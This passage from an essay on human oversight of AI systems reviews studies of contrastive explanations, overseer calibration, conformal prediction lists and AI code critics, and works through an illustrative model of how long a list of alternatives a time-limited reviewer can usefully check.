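An AI system can also mention an alternative without recommending it, by giving a contrastive explanation of why it chose one answer rather than another. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested such explanations on 628 people who were choosing exercises for others. A separate model predicted what a person would probably choose, and the explanation covered only the differences between that choice and the AI's.

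People who saw these explanations became better at making such decisions on their own than people who saw ordinary explanations, and they were no less accurate when working with the AI. Better skills might help an overseer catch errors later, but this result doesn't show that people caught more of the AI's mistakes while working with it. According to Jain and colleagues, earlier studies found that contrastive explanations reduce overreliance but make people reject more correct answers, the same trade-off that second opinions produced.

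Another approach is to ask overseers questions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plan for a writing task before deciding whether the AI's draft was ready. One group had to look for unstated assumptions in the plan. A second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, which is closer to thinking about an alternative. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

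Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort. Doing both exercises seemed no better and may have been worse. People still thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so an overseer's opinion of a method may be a poor guide to whether it works. Looking for a weak assumption is more like writing a reason against an answer, as Koriat and colleagues' volunteers did, than choosing from a list.

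### Whether overseers know when they are wrong

Most of these experiments measured accuracy or overreliance, and few measured calibration. Xu and colleagues asked people how confident they were, but compared the group that saw two answers with the unaided group only on accuracy. Jain and colleagues checked the calibration of their AI fact-checker, but their participants chose labels such as "Accurate" instead of giving probabilities. Shi and colleagues used a five-point scale from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", which does not convert directly to percentages. Ghosh and colleagues studied overreliance, mental effort and people's opinions of the exercises. The main results of these four studies therefore do not show whether a list of answers makes people surer of the mistakes they copy from it.

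Lu and colleagues found that second opinions made people more confident in their correct decisions. That would improve discrimination if confidence in wrong decisions rose by less, but it doesn't show whether people were better calibrated.

Khan and colleagues measured the calibration of human overseers by asking judges to state their confidence as a percentage. Judges had lower (better) Brier scores after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, and they tended to be underconfident. Their scores must have been better partly because they got more answers right, but their confidence was also informative. In debates where judges only read the transcript, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their judgments, and 94% of those judgments were right.

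Overall accuracy was 88%, so those figures imply that in every 100 judgments, about eight of the 12 errors were among the 35 judgments the judges were least sure of. Rechecking only those 35 would find about two-thirds of the errors, compared with about a third for 35 picked at random. GPT-4 Turbo was overconfident when it judged the same transcripts, so the good calibration may be due as much to the human judges as to the debate.

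An overseer's confidence matters more when a system uses it to decide whose answer to accept. Shi and colleagues tested another kind of assistance, in which a Gemini model split each question into parts and filled in most of the answers for people to review. People who used it reported more confidence than unaided people, so a rule that kept the AI's answer unless the person was more confident chose the person's answer more often. Combining human and AI answers this way was half a point less accurate with assisted people than with unaided people. That difference could be chance, but the extra confidence clearly did not justify choosing people's answers more often.

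## How many alternatives a person can usefully check

A longer list is more likely to contain the right answer, but it leaves less time for each entry. Suppose a doctor has ten minutes to check an AI system's diagnoses for the patient with the swollen calf. If the system lists ten diagnoses instead of one, each gets only a minute, and the doctor may read "blood clot" and move on without remembering the patient's long flight. The system has thought of the alternatives, which people find hard to do, but the doctor still has to check them.

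### A model of limited time

A small model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how the best length depends on the time available. Coverage rises from 60% with one entry to 92% with ten. A reader who spends t minutes on the right entry has this chance of recognizing it:

chance of recognition = 1 − e^(−0.5t)

One minute gives a 39% chance and five minutes give 92%. If the reader divides T minutes equally among n entries, the chance of ending up with the right answer is:

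success = coverage × (1 − e^(−0.5T/n))

The last column of the table is for a reader who picks an entry at random.

| Entries | Coverage | Success in 10 minutes | Success in 30 minutes | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.09 |

A list of two entries is best with ten minutes, and a list of five is best with thirty. Those lengths depend entirely on the invented numbers, so they aren't recommendations. But judging from the model, the best length seems to rise with the time available and the reader's skill. A reader who works three times as fast does as well in ten minutes as the original reader does in thirty, so an expert could use a longer list than a beginner.

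The coverage column represents an expert who always recognizes the right answer if it is on the list, and the random-choice column represents a guesser who picks any entry. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulated both kinds of reader. Longer lists can only help the expert, while the guesser here does best with one entry. Real overseers presumably fall in between.

The model also assumes that a reader may miss the right entry but never accepts a wrong one. People often accept wrong AI answers, and every extra entry is another chance to do so, which probably favors shorter lists.

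Dividing time equally is wasteful if the system has ranked its answers. In the table, the first entry is right 60% of the time, the second 15% and the third 7%. The best way to spend ten minutes is then about 5.7 minutes on the first, 2.9 on the second, 1.4 on the third and none on the rest. This gives a success rate of 0.72, even if the list has ten entries. A long list does no harm to a reader who can ignore the bottom of it. (A doctor might still give a clot more time than its probability suggests, because missing one is so dangerous.)

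Spending more time on higher-ranked entries works only if the ranking is good. If the first three entries were equally likely to be right, the same uneven division would succeed 60% of the time, compared with 67% for an equal one. Readers who anchor on the first suggestion may also give it more time than even a good ranking justifies. Shuffling the answers, as Shi and colleagues did, guards against this but hides the ranking. In the model, hiding the ranking lowers success from 72% to 67% with three entries and to 36% with ten, so shuffling is much safer for short lists.

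*Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) analyzes a similar trade-off for AI shopping assistants. In its model, the effort of searching a list grows with the logarithm of its length, so going from five products to ten takes no more extra effort than going from one to two. The shopper always finds the best product on the list, but can also put effort into describing what they want, which makes the recommendations more relevant. When the assistant samples products according to its beliefs about the shopper's taste, the best policy often combines some description with several recommendations. The result is theoretical, with no human trial, and a correct diagnosis is harder to recognize than a good product. Still, a doctor might gain more from telling the system about the long flight than from reading three more diagnoses.

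### Lists that grow with the model's uncertainty

A list of fixed length wastes the checker's time on easy cases and may be too short for hard ones. Conformal prediction chooses the length separately for each case, using past cases that have known answers and were not in the model's training data.

For each past case, the method calculates a score of one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the model found the right answer surprising. To cover the right answer with probability 1 − α, it sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in this position, rounded up to a whole number, as its threshold:

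(n + 1)(1 − α)

With 99 past patients and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th score. Suppose that score is 0.85. For a new patient, the method lists every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, meaning any that the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives a strain 90%, a clot 6% and an infection 4%, the list contains only the strain. If it gives them 45%, 35% and 16%, the list contains all three.

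On average, at least 90% of these lists will contain the right diagnosis, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as new patients resemble past ones. But Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, warn that researchers occasionally misread this guarantee as applying to each list. The lists could include the right diagnosis well over 90% of the time for common conditions and well under 90% of the time for rare ones.

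Varying the length of the lists could save an overseer a lot of time. Someone with 50 minutes for five cases has ten minutes for each on average. If four of the lists have one entry and take five minutes each, 30 minutes are left for the fifth case, which is enough to make a five-entry list worthwhile in the model above.

### Trials of conformal lists

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether people benefit from lists of varying length. They randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks and one of three list conditions, with 50 people in each combination. The tasks were to name an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in an online comment, or the type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. People saw no list, the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal list with about the same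 coverage as the three answers. They could always choose an answer that wasn't on the list.

The gains in the table are effect sizes, which give the difference in average accuracy as a multiple of the standard deviation between people.

| Task | Average length of conformal list | Gain from three answers over no list | Gain from conformal list over three answers | Accuracy of model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
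| Objects | 1.68 | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.5 | 83.3% |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 67.2% |
| Names | 1.82 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 91.1% |

People were significantly more accurate with conformal lists than with three fixed answers on every task. On emotions, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time with a conformal list and 55.4% with three answers. People with conformal lists were also significantly faster than both other groups on names, but response times did not differ significantly on the other two tasks.

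People chose an answer from the conformal list about as often as its stated coverage justified (on emotions, both figures were 92%). Their overall reliance on the list was therefore well calibrated, but this doesn't show that they rejected the list when it omitted the correct answer. On emotions and names, the model's first answer was more accurate than people's answers with any kind of help, so an overseer would have done better to accept it every time.

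The biggest gains came when the conformal list had only one entry, so much of its advantage may have come from showing fewer alternatives when the model's confidence was high. People did worse with longer lists, but people who saw no list also did worse on the same items, because those items were harder. In a follow-up on emotions, Cresswell and colleagues used the same model but lengthened the average list from 2.49 to 2.77 entries. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, a drop small enough to be chance.

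A much larger experiment separated the effect of a list's length from the difficulty of the photograph. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who sorted photographs into 16 categories. They showed each photograph with every list their conformal method could produce for it, so the same photograph appeared with lists of different lengths. When the list contained the right answer, people were more likely to choose it from a shorter list, except with very easy photographs.

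This is the most direct evidence that longer lists make the right answer harder to pick out. But it doesn't show that divided attention is the reason, because a shorter list also contains fewer tempting wrong answers, and even random guesses would be right more often.

In most of that experiment, people had to choose from the list. They were less accurate when they could also answer "Other" and pick something else, presumably because they rejected good lists too often. However, an overseer who must choose from the list can't correct the system when every entry is wrong. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies cases where people would have been right on their own but fail because of such a restriction, and finds a trade-off between average accuracy and how often this happens. Requiring overseers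 to choose from the list could therefore raise average accuracy but prevent some of the corrections that justify having an overseer.

Restricting choices has also worked in a task with many successive decisions. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game about containing wildfires. An AI agent narrowed the actions available at each step, and an algorithm learned how far to narrow them. Players with this help did about 30% better than players on their own and over 2% better than the agent alone. Since they beat an agent that was far better than unaided players, they must have contributed something. But choosing where to fight a fire is a different task from noticing that an AI system's explanation is false.

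### Very long lists

Conformal lists can become very long when there are many possible answers. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 people to label images using 1,000 categories. On hard images, people with conformal lists were right 74.2% of the time when the lists averaged 8 labels and 52.8% when they averaged about 51. Both sets of lists contained the right label for 90% of the images. The researchers suspect that the long lists were mentally tiring, but the two groups of images were different, so the images with longer lists may have been harder.

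They also distorted some images with effects such as blur and snow, which made the model much less accurate. The table gives people's accuracy on the hard distorted images.

| Average length of conformal list | No list | One label | Ten labels | Conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| 91 | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On the second group of images, people did better with the conformal lists, which averaged 91 labels, than with lists of ten. The lists of ten included the right label for only 20% of these images, while the conformal lists included it for 90%. A short list with poor coverage can be worse than a very long one. But people did no better with the conformal lists than with no list, and they may have skipped reading them.

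People shown longer lists also seemed to rely on them instead of searching for their own answers. On undistorted images, 39% of the people shown one label took all their answers from the display, compared with 95% of those shown ten labels and 90% of those shown conformal lists. This was mostly reasonable, because the lists usually contained the right label. But an overseer with the same habit would rarely find an answer that the AI system had missed.

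### What a reader should do with a set

A conformal list shows which answers are plausible enough to include but not how plausible each one is. Hullman and colleagues object that this makes it unclear how best to use the list. A person with no information beyond the model's can act directly on a calibrated probability but has no equally obvious way to use a set of answers.

Suppose a doctor initially gives a strain a probability of 1/2, a clot 1/3 and an infection 1/6. A conformal list with 90% coverage then contains only the clot and the infection. Hullman and colleagues describe several strategies, which lead to different conclusions here:

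- The doctor could use the list to check their own judgment, dividing 90% between the listed diagnoses in proportion to their initial probabilities and leaving 10% for the strain. The clot then gets 60% and the infection 30%.
- The doctor could rule out the strain and treat the other two as equally likely, giving each 50%.
- A cautious doctor could choose the treatment whose worst result is least bad if either listed diagnosis is right, without assigning any probabilities.

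The first strategy applies the 90% to this particular list, which is the misreading Hullman and colleagues warn about. It also ignores any evidence the doctor has that the model lacks. If the patient has just mentioned pulling a muscle, the doctor may be right to put the strain back.

Ranking the entries or adding probabilities would partly answer the objection. Zhang and colleagues sorted their conformal lists by the model's confidence, whereas Cresswell and colleagues deliberately withheld the order. But adding probabilities brings back the original problem, because the coverage guarantee doesn't ensure that each entry's probability is well calibrated.

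### Reading several inconsistent answers

Language models often give an overseer paragraphs to compare instead of short labels. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, asked 252 people to read one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly said the United Kingdom and others said Germany, with similar supporting details. People then answered three questions about what they had read.

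When the passages disagreed, people thought less of the AI system's ability but understood the information better. The benefit was greater with two passages than with three. Lee and colleagues also estimated that reading two passages would help comprehension more as the system became more accurate, but that reading three would harm both comprehension and people's view of the system.

This fits the idea that a second answer prompts closer reading and a third becomes a burden. But every participant read passages on the same question, and the researchers divided them among 14 combinations of passages, with about 18 people for each. A reader can also understand a passage without noticing that it is false. The study is a reason to test two answers against three in other settings, but it isn't evidence that two is the right number.

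### Lists of possible bugs

An AI critic lists possible problems with an answer, which is different from listing rival diagnoses. At most one rival diagnosis can be right, so a person can stop checking after finding it. A program can have several bugs or none, so a reviewer has to check every bug the critic lists.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, to point out errors in code. Contractors created difficult tests by inserting subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

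The more claims a critique made, the likelier it was to include the real bug. Longer critiques also contained more trivial complaints and more hallucinated bugs, which are problems the critic made up. The researchers built a way to adjust this balance. Their system generated 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest value of:

predicted quality + length bonus × number of passages criticized

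Raising the bonus selected longer critiques, which missed fewer problems but raised more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for human reviewers. If the attention model is right, the best setting depends on how long each claim takes to check. A reviewer may need less time to check ten claims by running the code than to check two about how it handles a rare security problem.

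Contractors could also start from CriticGPT's critique and edit it. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer hallucinated bugs and trivial complaints, so the people helped mainly by removing bad comments. The teams still raised more false alarms than people working without CriticGPT.

The critic also found problems in ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, people who reviewed the answer with its critique found a serious one 24% of the time. Without critiques, a second reviewer rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time. An overseer using the critic this way would find about four times as many serious problems per review, but about three-quarters of the reviews would find none. CriticGPT is old by current standards,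 and newer critics may raise fewer false alarms. But a longer list will still contain a larger share of false alarms unless every additional claim is as reliable as the first.

### Whether these studies measured attention

Most of these studies measured possible effects of divided attention, not attention itself. Cresswell and colleagues measured accuracy and response time, but a slow response could mean careful comparison or confusion. Zhang and colleagues suggested that mental effort might explain why people with ten labels or a conformal list took slightly longer over the whole study than those with one label or none, but they did not measure effort. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's result on list length concerns only accuracy.

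In *Give Me a Choice* (2024), people did a task with AI support that let them choose from one, two, four or six actions. Those with one action reported a lower task load than those with four or six. They also decided faster and more accurately than the other groups, but felt less autonomous. Accuracy and speed did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions, although accuracy appeared to decline as the number rose. People with one action had little left to decide, so their better accuracy may reflect the quality of the AI system's selection more than their own attention.

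*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) compared reading one response from a language model with reading many. Reading many did not significantly increase workload, as measured by a standard questionnaire. The researchers suspect that people may not have engaged with the extra responses thoroughly enough to feel the difference. If so, the result reflects skimming, which is the problem that a longer list might cause. A workload questionnaire can't distinguish skimming from checking every response easily.

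A more direct test would give people the same cases with lists of different lengths and a fixed amount of time, then record how long they spent on each entry. Eye tracking could measure this, as could a screen that hides each explanation until the reader clicks on it. The time limit matters because people can otherwise make up for a longer list by working longer, as the medical students with checklists did. Cresswell and colleagues also let people take as long as they liked, so their trial can't show which entries an overseer would neglect under a time limit.
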